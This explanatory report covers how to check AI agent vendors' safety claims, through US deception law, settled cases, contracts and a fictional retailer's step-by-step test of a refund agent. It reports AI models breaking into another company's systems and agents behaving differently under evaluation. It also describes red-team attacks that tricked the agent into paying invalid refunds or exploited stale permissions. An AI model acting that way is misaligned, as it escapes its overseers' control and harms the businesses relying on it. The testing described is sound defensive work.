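Vendors have good reasons to keep some audit material private. Fraudsters could reuse the 12 requests that beat the refund agent if the vendor published them. Test logs may contain real customers' data, and a full report may reveal designs that rivals could copy. SOC 2 rules restrict the report to readers who know enough about the system to understand it, so a vendor that doesn't post one isn't necessarily hiding anything.

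These reasons rarely justify withholding everything. A fraudster learns almost nothing from knowing that the agent paid 0.4 per cent of invalid requests. The vendor can publish the failure rate, the product version, the tester's name, and the number and type of attacks, while withholding the wording of the attacks that worked. It can publish more once it has fixed the weaknesses. SOC 2 reports already have a shorter public version, called SOC 3, though it leaves out the detailed tests and results.

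The retailer can read the rest under a non-disclosure agreement. If the vendor won't hand over a copy, the retailer's security specialist could read it on the vendor's screen and question the auditor. The agreement should let the retailer share what it learns with its lawyers, insurer and regulators, and warn customers if their data is at risk.

A non-disclosure agreement is much less useful to a journalist, who could read the report but not write about it. The vendor could instead let the auditor confirm specific facts on the record, such as whether the audit covered the version now on sale and whether any serious finding remains open. If the vendor refuses, the journalist can report that the vendor cites an audit but won't let the auditor say what it covered.

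## How the law treats unsupported safety claims

A regulator can order the refund vendor to hand over its evidence, while a journalist can only report that the vendor refused to share it. In the United States that regulator is usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and applies to AI agents as it does to ordinary consumer products.

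### Evidence before the claim

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

An objective claim also implies that the company has grounds for it. The FTC therefore requires a company to have a reasonable basis for the claim before making it, a rule known as the substantiation doctrine. Suppose the refund vendor advertises in March that its guardrails stop 99 per cent of fraudulent requests, runs its first test in June, and finds that they stop 99.2 per cent. The claim was true, but the vendor still broke the rule because it had no reasonable basis for the claim in March.

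This rule mostly helps regulators. Customers can't sue under the FTC Act. Competitors can sue over false advertising under another federal law, the Lanham Act, but they generally have to prove that a claim is false or misleading, not just that the vendor had no evidence for it.

The amount of evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A company that mentions a particular kind of proof, such as "independent tests", must have at least that proof. Experts have not settled on a standard for AI. Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) predicts that companies will need information about how they trained and tested the model. The refund vendor would struggle to justify having no tests, since an overnight run costs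 little and a mistaken payment costs its customers money.

### Where praise ends

The FTC generally ignores puffery, the legal term for obvious exaggeration that customers don't take seriously. Vendors' phrases range from puffery to claims that anyone with access could test.

| Phrase | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "The agent your team will love" | Praise |
| "Enterprise-grade guardrails" | Uncertain, and dependent on what surrounds it |
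| "Guardrails block unsafe actions" | Probably an objective claim, though the vendor could argue about what "unsafe" means |
| "A human is always in control" | An objective claim, and false if the agent pays refunds overnight with nobody watching |
| "Blocked 98 per cent of attacks" | An objective claim that needs a test behind it |

No standard defines "enterprise-grade", so on its own the phrase may count as praise. But it implies that guardrails exist, so a vendor with none would be making a false claim. The FTC also considers the overall impression the marketing gives. If the phrase appears beside a chart of blocked attacks, a reasonable buyer might think the vendor has measured how well the guardrails work.

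A pending lawsuit may show what limits the law places on such phrases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and News From The States reports that the state opens its complaint with a screenshot of the words "Built with safety in mind", followed by "Not so."

### Four settled cases

No court has ruled on a safety claim about a business agent in a case like the refund vendor's. The closest official actions are three by the FTC and one by the Texas Attorney General (2024) against companies accused of overstating the accuracy or usefulness of their AI products. All four companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

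| Company and product | Claim | Allegation | Buyers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98 per cent accurate | About 53 per cent accurate on non-academic text | People checking online text, including marketing copy | Must have evidence for claims and publish a description of it |
| Evolv, weapons scanners | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed weapons, and gave up to 50 per cent false alarms at higher sensitivity | Schools, hospitals and stadiums | No misleading claims, and some schools may cancel their contracts |
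| Pieces, summaries of patients' conditions | Fewer than 1 "severe hallucination" in 100,000 | The rate was "likely inaccurate" | At least four hospitals | Must disclose accuracy and explain how far staff should rely on the product |
| Air AI, a conversational agent sold with business coaching | Replaces human service staff, earns buyers large sums and comes with a refund guarantee | Buyers lost up to $250,000, and the company rarely paid refunds | Small businesses and entrepreneurs | $18 million judgment, of which the operators pay $50,000, and a ban on selling business opportunities |

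In three of the four cases, the buyers were mainly businesses or institutions, so consumer protection law can reach sales between businesses. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* makes this point about Pieces.

According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), Workado's detector failed on the marketing text its customers submitted because the underlying model was suited only to academic writing.

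The Workado order requires the company to post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a new claim about a detector's effectiveness. This remedy is unusually useful to outsiders. The order requires no payment, but each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

Evolv's case also concerned an outside test. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, describes the allegation that Evolv advertised a report by a "fully independent third party" without disclosing that it had helped design the experiment and remove negative findings. NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a favourable 25-page report but withheld a 52-page one, in which the scanners detected only 58 per cent of knives. A buyer who asked only whether an independent body had tested the scanners could have been misled.

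Evolv replied that it was "pleased that the FTC did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to PYMNTS. The company said the dispute was about its past marketing. But the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student.

Pieces made the claim that would be hardest to prove. By the rule of three for tests with no failures, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. At two minutes per summary, a clinician would need 10,000 hours to check them. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its published rate was accurate. It paid nothing in the settlement, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations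 Against Health Care AI Company*. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces can either explain how it calculates its metrics or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

Air AI is the only one of the four that sold something like an agent, but the FTC's case was mostly about earnings and refunds, so it offers little guidance on guardrails. A more recent case involved something closer to a restraint claim. National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026) describes three marketing firms that sold an AI service to small businesses. The firms said the service targeted ads using conversations picked up by consumers' devices, and that the consumers had agreed to this. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that nobody had asked consumers for consent. The firms agreed to pay $930,000.

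Two of those firms also faced a charge of giving the third misleading sales material that provided the means to deceive its customers. An AI laboratory might face a similar charge if it gave the refund vendor false statements to put on the vendor's website.

### Why a first offence can be cheap

Air AI's operators will pay less than 0.3 per cent of the $18 million judgment because they can't afford the rest. Evolv paid nothing under its order because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC can't recover money for past deception through its power to seek court injunctions. The FTC had more ways to seek money from Air AI because it accused the company of breaking specific rules on telemarketing and business opportunities.

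Even the cancellation right in the Evolv order divided the commissioners. Evolv's multi-year school contracts had no such right, so a school that left early could have owed all the remaining fees. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but argued that the FTC was rewriting contracts without authority from Congress. Ferguson replied that the order only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had won by deception, though he said it was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority.

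An agent vendor might therefore gain from a false claim even if it eventually had to settle. Suppose the claim brings in $300,000 a year, there is a 2 per cent chance that the FTC acts, and a settlement would cost $500,000 in legal fees, refunds and lost sales. The expected cost is only $10,000.

### What companies tell investors

A vendor's claims can also mislead its investors. US securities law bans false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead by omitting a material fact. In private lawsuits, investors must generally also prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that its statement caused their loss.

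The best-known AI cases so far involve investment advisers, who must follow stricter advertising rules. In March 2024 the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, announced settlements with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said that it used clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments. According to The Logic, it never got beyond planning to do so. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

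Both firms exaggerated what their AI did. Chandrasekhar and colleagues argue that a company can mislead investors just as badly by playing down an agent's limits. For example, a listed vendor might announce that its agents handle 80 per cent of customer requests, but not mention that employees must correct many of the answers and that attackers have hijacked the agents twice. If its share price fell when these facts came out, investors could call the announcement a half-truth.

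The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. A vendor that never mentions its agents' safety is therefore less exposed to a half-truth claim than one that praises the agents and leaves out the problems, though other rules require listed companies to disclose material risks.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues also warn that specific claims are easier to challenge because they are easier to test against failure rates and records of human involvement. They advise companies to keep evidence for such claims and to update the claims. A cautious marketing department could instead make every claim vaguer to avoid challenges.

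### The FTC's 2026 investigation

In the summer of 2026, the FTC began investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had broken consumer protection law. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR, which evaluates the companies' models.

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal document demands, each more than 50 pages long. In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Curi (2026) reports from an unnamed source that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. With all of these documents, the FTC could compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time, which no outside researcher has been able to do.

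CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered CBS's questions when the investigation became public two weeks earlier. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, and it may close the investigation without doing so.

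Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has rejected the idea that an agent's independence protects the company behind it. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said in September, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, also quotes him as saying that "audit trails tell the real story", and concludes that companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced.

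This applies to the furniture retailer itself, because it gives the refund agent its instructions. If the retailer tells shoppers that its refund assistant "never shares your data", it needs its own reasonable basis for the claim, and a sentence copied from the vendor's website probably isn't one.

Zweifel-Keegan adds that the FTC could enforce the promises that AI companies made at the White House in September. The accord has no penalties of its own, but a company that publicly says it has an independent auditor when it doesn't may be deceiving its customers.

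Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In 2025 the FTC cancelled its earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, after Ferguson had objected to punishing a developer for what others might do with its product. That reasoning doesn't protect a vendor that makes false claims about its own product, and Ferguson supported the Evolv complaint in full.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

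State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection laws, and many have turned their attention to OpenAI since its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. In August, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) told the company in a letter that it had tested a model "without reasonable controls or oversight". Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena about OpenAI's safeguards.

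Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. They also allege that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Florida's earlier suit makes similar accusations. EPIC, a privacy group that welcomed Florida's suit, says the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

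OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them. It told reporters that it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said outside experts review its policies and its model's behaviour, and that it wants rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

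The states still have to prove these claims. Most of the allegations concern people who chat with ChatGPT, not businesses that buy agents. But the one about adequate testing also matters for agents, because it raises the question of how much testing a company must do before it can tell the public that its product is safe.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of "frontier" AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Frontier models are those that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as help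 with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing these risks, and may not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. If a developer's framework requires an outside test before each release, and the developer skips the test but tells the public that it followed the framework, the state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

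Large developers write their own frameworks, and a vague framework is easier to comply with. They can also change their frameworks, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy, but must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days.

SB 53 gives the furniture retailer little direct help. The refund vendor doesn't train frontier models, and paying $5,000 to a fraudster is not a catastrophe under the law. If the AI laboratory that developed the agent's model lied about following its framework, California could act against the laboratory, but the retailer still wouldn't know whether the vendor's payment limit works.

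### Honesty or silence

Deception law punishes companies for what they say far more often than for what they leave out. A vendor worried about liability can publish better evidence, but replacing a number with praise or deleting the claim is cheaper. This resembles the model in which heavier penalties for selective disclosure lead some companies to publish nothing.

Vendors with good evidence can still make claims safely by being specific. "In October our agent paid 12 of 3,000 invalid requests" is hard to challenge if the test took place as described, whereas "our agent stops fraud" becomes false once a single fraud succeeds. Liability should therefore push vendors towards narrow, dated claims and away from sweeping ones, if buyers reward them for it.

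The law can also require companies to disclose information. Workado has to describe its evidence whenever it makes a covered claim, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. Most agent vendors have no such duty. The threat of a lawsuit probably deters them from the boldest falsehoods but does little to make them produce test results, so buyers who want those results have to ask for them.

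### What a contract can add

A business buyer can turn a marketing claim into a warranty, which is a contractual promise. If the claim is false, the buyer can then sue without waiting for a regulator or proving that the vendor meant to deceive it. Under US sales law, a seller's statement of fact can become a warranty, but its opinion or praise generally can't, which is much the same distinction the FTC draws. The sales rules were written for goods, and courts differ on whether they cover online software, so a buyer is safer with the promise in writing.

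Standard contracts often take away what the website offers.

| Term | What the vendor's standard contract may provide | What the retailer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The product comes "as is" | A promise that the payment software rejects unapproved refunds above $200 |
| Entire agreement | Only the signed contract counts, and earlier statements don't | An appendix with the safety claims the retailer relied on |
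| Audit rights | A copy of the SOC 2 report | Permission to test each new version, and access to the logs after an incident |
| Liability | No more than the last 12 months' fees | A higher limit for wrong payments and leaked data |
| Ending the contract | No early exit | A right to cancel and recover prepaid fees if a safety claim is untrue |

The liability limit can matter more than the warranty. Suppose the retailer pays $2,000 a month for the agent, and over six weeks fraudsters obtain 400 refunds of $190 each, a loss of $76,000. If the contract limits liability to 12 months' fees, the retailer recovers at most $24,000, even if the vendor admits that it broke its promise.

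A disclaimer doesn't always protect the vendor. Ferguson notes in his Evolv statement that a customer who signed a contract because of a material misrepresentation can generally cancel it and get its money back. But the customer may have to prove this in court, where the vendor will point to the clause that says earlier statements don't count. In some industries, the law restricts disclaimers directly. The SEC found that Global Predictions' client contract contained an unlawful clause limiting the firm's liability, though the rule behind that finding applies to investment advisers and not to software vendors.

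Vendors can reasonably object to some of these requests. A vendor with 5,000 customers can't let each of them inspect its offices, and unlimited liability for a $2,000-a-month product could bankrupt it. The retailer could accept a recent outside test instead of doing its own inspection, and ask for a right to investigate only after something has gone wrong.

A small retailer may not be able to negotiate much. The appendix is probably the easiest term to get, because the vendor would be promising only what it already advertises. If the vendor agrees to include the $200 limit but not "a human is always in control", the retailer should plan its own checks on the overnight refunds.

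## Checking one vendor's claims step by step

The furniture retailer will negotiate better if it knows which of the refund vendor's claims the evidence supports. It can find out in eight steps. This example is set in November 2026, and the companies, documents and test results are fictional.

### Step 1: Collect the statements

The retailer copies every sentence about safety from the vendor's sales page, manual, standard contract and folder of certificates. It adds the system card that the AI laboratory published for the underlying model. It notes the source, date and product version beside each sentence, and saves a copy because the vendor can change its website at any time. The retailer would also include investor filings if the vendor were publicly listed, but this vendor is privately owned and publishes none.

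The search turns up 31 statements, most of which repeat the four claims on the sales page.

The list should include features the retailer didn't ask for, because a buyer that checks only what it ordered would miss any claims about extras. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, reviewed 13 federal AI purchases for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). In one, an agency bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot the agency had never requested.

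### Step 2: Rewrite each claim so that it could be false

"The agent's guardrails block unsafe actions" could mean that they block some unsafe actions or all of them. Neither reading helps the retailer, which gets about 200 invalid refund requests a month and could tolerate one or two wrong payments. It therefore sets the limit at 1 per cent of invalid requests.

| Claim on the sales page | What the retailer will check |
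|---|---|
| The agent's guardrails block unsafe actions | At its default settings, version 4.3 pays fewer than 1 per cent of requests for $200 or less that break the refund policy |
| A human is always in control | Whenever the agent pays refunds, an employee is approving them or watching |
| The agent acts only within its permissions | The agent's credential allows only the five actions listed in the manual |
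| The company is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 | The certificate covers the team that builds the refund agent |

The vendor never promised 1 per cent, so the retailer sends the vendor these versions and invites it to suggest others. The certificate claim is easy to confirm as worded, but the certificate matters to this purchase only if its scope includes the refund agent.

### Step 3: Compare the vendor's documents

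| Subject | Sales page | Manual | Standard contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | "Block unsafe actions" | The filter "may not detect every policy violation" | The product comes "as is" |
| Human control | "A human is always in control" | The agent "clears the overnight queue unattended" | The customer must supervise the agent |
| Permissions | "Acts only within its permissions" | Lists five permitted actions | The customer must set the permissions |
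| Certificate | "Certified to ISO/IEC 42001" | Nothing | Nothing |

The manual directly contradicts the sales page about human control. The contract's "as is" clause is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the vendor doesn't want to pay if the guardrails fail, not that they do fail.

The retailer should also look for terms that appear after the sale, such as those employees must accept by ticking a box when they log in. The *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on buying technology, makes such extra terms unenforceable.

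### Step 4: Grade the evidence

The retailer grades the evidence for each claim from 0 to 4.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A slogan with nothing behind it |
| 1 | The vendor's assertion | A manual or written answer that explains the claim but reports no test |
| 2 | The vendor's own test, with its method | "We sent 2,000 requests, chosen as follows, and the agent paid 9 it should have refused" |
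| 3 | An outside test, with a tester the vendor chose | A report from a laboratory that the vendor hired |
| 4 | An outside test, with a tester somebody else chose, or a test the buyer repeated | A government institute's report, or the retailer's own trial |

The scale ranks evidence by who controlled the test, because auditors in Gujarat reported far more accurately once the plants they audited no longer chose and paid them. Since the scale doesn't measure how well a test was carried out, a careful grade 2 test of 5,000 requests can be more informative than a grade 3 test of 50. The retailer therefore also records the method and the number of trials, and doesn't average the grades, since a well-documented certificate can't make up for an untested payment filter.

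Many vendors will offer a completed questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) asks companies to assess their own controls, including whether they review their audit policies every year. It also has a section where they can justify their answers and provide evidence. A "yes" without evidence gets grade 1, but a vendor that attaches a test report can get a 2 or a 3.

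Two employees grade the evidence separately and then compare their results, since even professional ESG raters disagree about facts on the public record. In this example they agree on all four claims. The guardrail claim gets a 3 because the vendor hired a laboratory that sent 3,000 invalid requests in October and found that the agent paid 12 of them. The certificate claim also gets a 3, and the other two claims get a 1.

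### Step 5: Check what the evidence covers

A high grade means little if the evidence is about a different product. The laboratory tested version 4.2, but in early November the vendor released version 4.3, which runs on a newer model, so the retailer has no test results for the version it would use.

The laboratory also measured only wrong payments and wrong refusals, so its report doesn't show whether the agent sends one customer another customer's address. The AI laboratory's system card covers the newer model, but without the refund tools.

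The certificate's scope is "development of customer service software at the Dublin office". A salesperson has mentioned engineers in Lisbon, so the retailer can't assume the certificate covers the refund agent.

### Step 6: Ask for what is missing

The retailer sends the vendor five requests and allows ten business days. It can base the requests on advice from Chandrasekhar and colleagues, who recommend that companies support their claims about agents with testing, deployment records, limits on scope and defined requirements for human review.

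| Request | The vendor's reply |
|---|---|
| Test results for version 4.3 | None yet, but "no change affects safety" |
| The 12 requests that beat version 4.2 | Refused, because fraudsters could reuse them |
| The name of whoever watches the overnight queue | Nobody does, though customers can add an approver |
| A list of everything the agent's credential allows | Sent the same day |
| The location of the team that builds the agent | No reply after two reminders |

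The retailer records each reply with its date and any reason given. The vendor has a good reason to withhold the 12 requests. It has given no reason for not saying where its engineers work, but this doesn't show that the certificate excludes them.

Vendors may answer fewer questions from people who aren't buying. Most companies didn't reply when Staufer and colleagues asked them for corrections. A journalist who gets no reply could ask one of the vendor's customers to send the vendor the same questions.

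### Step 7: Run a small test

After getting the vendor's written permission, the retailer connects version 4.3 to a copy of its order system, with invented customers and an empty payment account. It notes the version number before and after the test, in case the vendor updates the agent partway through.

Employees write 300 invalid requests and 300 valid ones, and record the correct decision beside each before the agent sees it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate*, part of a standard for Australian government agents, calls this a "ground truth" evaluation. Running all 600 requests costs about $30 at 5 cents each. Writing them costs more because it takes 50 hours at five minutes each, and the retailer can't save much of that time by rewording the same ten requests.

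The tests of forbidden actions should include changing the agent's permissions while it is running. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, describes a hypothetical customer support agent that keeps relying on an old decision about what it may do. An attacker exploits this and eventually reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds. To check for this weakness, the retailer lowers the approval limit from $200 to $100 during the test and requests $150.

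| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 300 invalid requests for $200 or less | The agent paid 3 |
| 300 valid requests for $200 or less | The agent refused 9 |
| 24 forbidden actions, sent directly with the agent's credential | The software rejected all 24 |
| 5 requests for $150 after the limit fell to $100 | The software held all 5 for approval |
| Stop button pressed while the agent worked through a queue | The agent stopped after 4 seconds and 2 more refunds |
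| 50 invalid refunds above $200, planted among 500 in the approval queue | Employees caught 30 |

The agent paid 1 per cent of the invalid requests, but the test included only 300 of them, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. At 200 invalid requests a month, the retailer could expect between zero and six wrong payments, costing at most $1,200.

Fraudsters could do more damage than that because they adapt. The retailer gives one employee an afternoon to trick the agent, and on her 37th attempt she gets a $180 refund with a method she could now repeat.

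The 600 requests ran overnight. The log shows that the agent paid 294 refunds, three of them invalid, and the approver column is blank for all 294.

The employees' catch rate of 60 per cent describes the retailer, not the vendor. It may also be higher than it would be in normal work, because the employees knew they were using a test system and one refund in ten was bad.

### Step 8: Set terms for what happens next

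The test results apply to version 4.3 as of November, so the contract has to address later versions. The retailer can start from wording in the Australian template, which covers similar issues.

| Subject | What the retailer asks for | What the Australian template provides |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 14 days' notice of a new version or model, and time to repeat the 600 requests before it goes live | The buyer must approve the underlying model, and any change that breaks agreed requirements such as where it processes data |
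| Logs | The time, amount, approver and product version for every refund, in a file that the agent can't alter | The system keeps logs automatically, and the buyer can see them at any time during the contract |
| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours if the agent makes unauthorised payments or reveals personal data, including at another customer | The seller must tell the buyer immediately if it knows of or suspects an incident or hazard |
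| Stopping the agent | A stop control that works within five seconds | A "circuit breaker" that the buyer can operate and that stops the system immediately |

Under the template, a seller may use only a model the buyer has specified or approved. If the buyer specifies a family of models, the seller could switch models within it without asking, so the retailer should name the exact model.

The incident term covers the vendor's other customers because they may discover a problem first. If a fraudster finds a request that works at a shoe shop, the sofa retailer needs to know before the fraudster tries the same request on its agent.

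### The finished table

| Claim | Best evidence | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's guardrails block unsafe actions | Grade 4 for version 4.3, but small, and grade 3 for version 4.2 | Version 4.3 paid 3 of 300 invalid requests, and version 4.2 paid 12 of 3,000 | Partly supported |
| A human is always in control | Grade 4 | The agent paid 294 refunds overnight with nobody approving or watching, as its manual describes | Contradicted |
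| The agent acts only within its permissions | Grade 4 | The software rejected all 24 forbidden actions | Supported |
| The company is certified to ISO/IEC 42001 | Grade 3, for the Dublin office | The vendor holds a certificate but did not say whether it covers the refund agent's team | Unverified |

A claim is supported if evidence of grade 3 or 4 matches the version, configuration and harm, and is strong enough to settle the question. It is partly supported if good evidence covers only part of the claim or leaves the answer uncertain, or if the only matching evidence is the vendor's own test. It is unverified if no test or document settles it either way, and contradicted if evidence about the product conflicts with it.

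Even a supported claim may leave the retailer with a risk. One of the agent's five permitted actions is to read any order in the system. The agent stays within its permissions when it does this, but the permissions are wider than a refund agent needs.

The retailer or a journalist who publishes the results should describe the evidence and not just the verdict.

| Verdict | A fair public statement | A statement that goes too far |
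|---|---|---|
| Supported | "In November 2026, the payment and order software rejected all 24 forbidden actions we tried with version 4.3" | "The agent is safe" |
| Partly supported | "The agent paid 3 of 300 invalid requests, too few to show whether its error rate is below 1 per cent" | "The guardrails work" |
| Unverified | "The vendor has a certificate for its Dublin office but did not tell us whether the refund agent's team works there" | "The certificate claim is false" |
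| Contradicted | "The sales page promises constant human control, but the agent paid 294 refunds overnight with nobody watching" | "The vendor lied" |

A test of the vendor's software can't show that the vendor lied, because it can't establish what the vendor knew or intended. The marketing department may have written the claim without reading the manual. The retailer should show the vendor the finding before publishing it, and if the vendor corrects the page, the published account should say so. The retailer must also check whether its contract or a non-disclosure agreement prohibits publishing test results.

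A regulator could go further with the unverified claims, because a US company needs evidence for an objective claim before it advertises it.

### Where the method goes wrong

The verdict depends heavily on how the retailer rewrites a claim. If the guardrail claim had been "the agent pays fewer than 5 per cent of invalid requests", the same three wrong payments would have supported it, because the whole confidence interval is below 5 per cent. They would have contradicted a claim of "fewer than 0.1 per cent". A vendor that disagrees with a verdict can reasonably ask who chose the threshold, so the retailer should set it before the test and publish it with the result.

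Small tests also give inconclusive results for many good products. Suppose the true rate of wrong payments is 0.4 per cent, as the October test suggested. With 300 invalid requests, the agent would have to make no mistakes to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is below 1 per cent, and it would have only a 30 per cent chance of doing so. The chance rises to about 63 per cent with 1,000 requests and 99 per cent with 3,000. The test is almost useless for detecting rarer failures. If the agent reveals another customer's address once in 10,000 cases, the retailer's 600 requests have about a 6 per cent chance of exposing the problem.

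Buyers could pool their results. If 20 retailers each tested the same version and settings with 300 different invalid requests, together they would have 6,000 test results. Public buyers have been slow to share like this. GAO examined AI purchases at four agencies in depth and found that none was systematically collecting lessons from buying AI. It recommended that they start, and all four agreed.

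An honest small vendor can look worse than it is. A company with four employees may have built a careful agent but have no certificates, outside tests or staff to fill in forms. The control framework behind the Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire has 247 objectives, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). At 15 minutes each, they would take one person about 62 hours. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of vendors' self-reports in public purchasing, asked vendors whether documentation requirements might deter them from seeking a local government contract.

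The retailer's own test partly corrects for this bias, because it uses the same 600 requests for every vendor's agent, and a small vendor can earn a grade 4 like any other. The retailer should not reject a vendor before step 7 just because its grades are low.

A vendor can look better than it is by sending a SOC 2 report, two ISO certificates and an 80-page safety report that are all grade 3 and don't cover refunds. Step 5 should catch this, but a tired employee may give the vendor credit for the amount of paperwork. The vendor could also supply a trial version with stricter settings than the version it sells. To detect that, the retailer can repeat 50 of its requests after launch, with the payment software set to block them.

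The six cyber agencies warn that agents can change their behaviour during an evaluation. Realistic customer names and order histories make this less likely, but the retailer can't rule it out. It should also compare the test results with a sample of real refunds from the first months of use.

Finally, the check takes time. If the other steps add 30 hours to the 50 spent writing requests, it costs $4,000 at $50 an hour, or two months' fees for a $2,000-a-month agent. A smaller shop could compare the documents and try the forbidden actions in a day or two, which in this example would have been enough to reach the verdicts on human control and permissions.

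### What government buying guidance adds

Governments have begun to publish advice on buying and using agents. Much of it is about the buyer's conduct, which the eight steps mostly don't cover.

The most useful addition is a baseline. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for agencies in New South Wales, Australia, recommends recording the current error rate, processing time and customer satisfaction before a pilot begins. If the furniture retailer's employees wrongly paid 4 of last month's 200 invalid requests, or 2 per cent, an agent that wrongly pays 1 per cent would be an improvement, even though its vendor's claim is only partly supported.

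The New South Wales guidance also recommends a named owner for each agent, with a default limit of three to five agents per owner, and a rehearsal in which people take over the agent's work. It advises agencies to confirm that guardrails and shutdown paths work. None of its checklists is mandatory, and the pilot checklist has only one item on the vendor, which is whether the product fits the agency's "values and risk controls".

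Australia's federal standard is stricter. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on agents in June. Under its *Whole of AI lifecycle* section, agencies must make a person accountable for an agent's decisions. They must also test whether agents stay within their constraints and access controls, which is close to step 7. The addendum also requires agencies to test an agent's memory. The retailer could do this by giving the agent one customer's address and checking whether the address appears in the next customer's conversation.

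The six cyber agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which may rule out a refund agent because it handles both money and home addresses. They also recommend giving an agent more access and autonomy gradually, as it proves reliable. The retailer could start with refunds of up to $20 and raise the limit after each month without a serious mistake. At the $20 limit, six wrong payments in a month would cost at most $120.

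The US General Services Administration has proposed a contract clause on protecting government data in large language models. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June 2026 draft would impose substantial obligations on contractors that process such data. The clause wouldn't protect a private retailer's data, but if it became final, a vendor that also sold to the government would have to comply with it.

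All of this advice assumes the buyer has staff who can follow it. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they had limited access to technical experts. Staff on one Department of Veterans Affairs project struggled to set good criteria for choosing a vendor. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Key questions to ask* says procurement officials are unlikely to have all the answers and lists questions to take to colleagues in technology, project management and leadership. At the furniture retailer, the colleague with the best answers may be someone who has handled refunds for ten years and knows what false reasons customers give when they ask for one.
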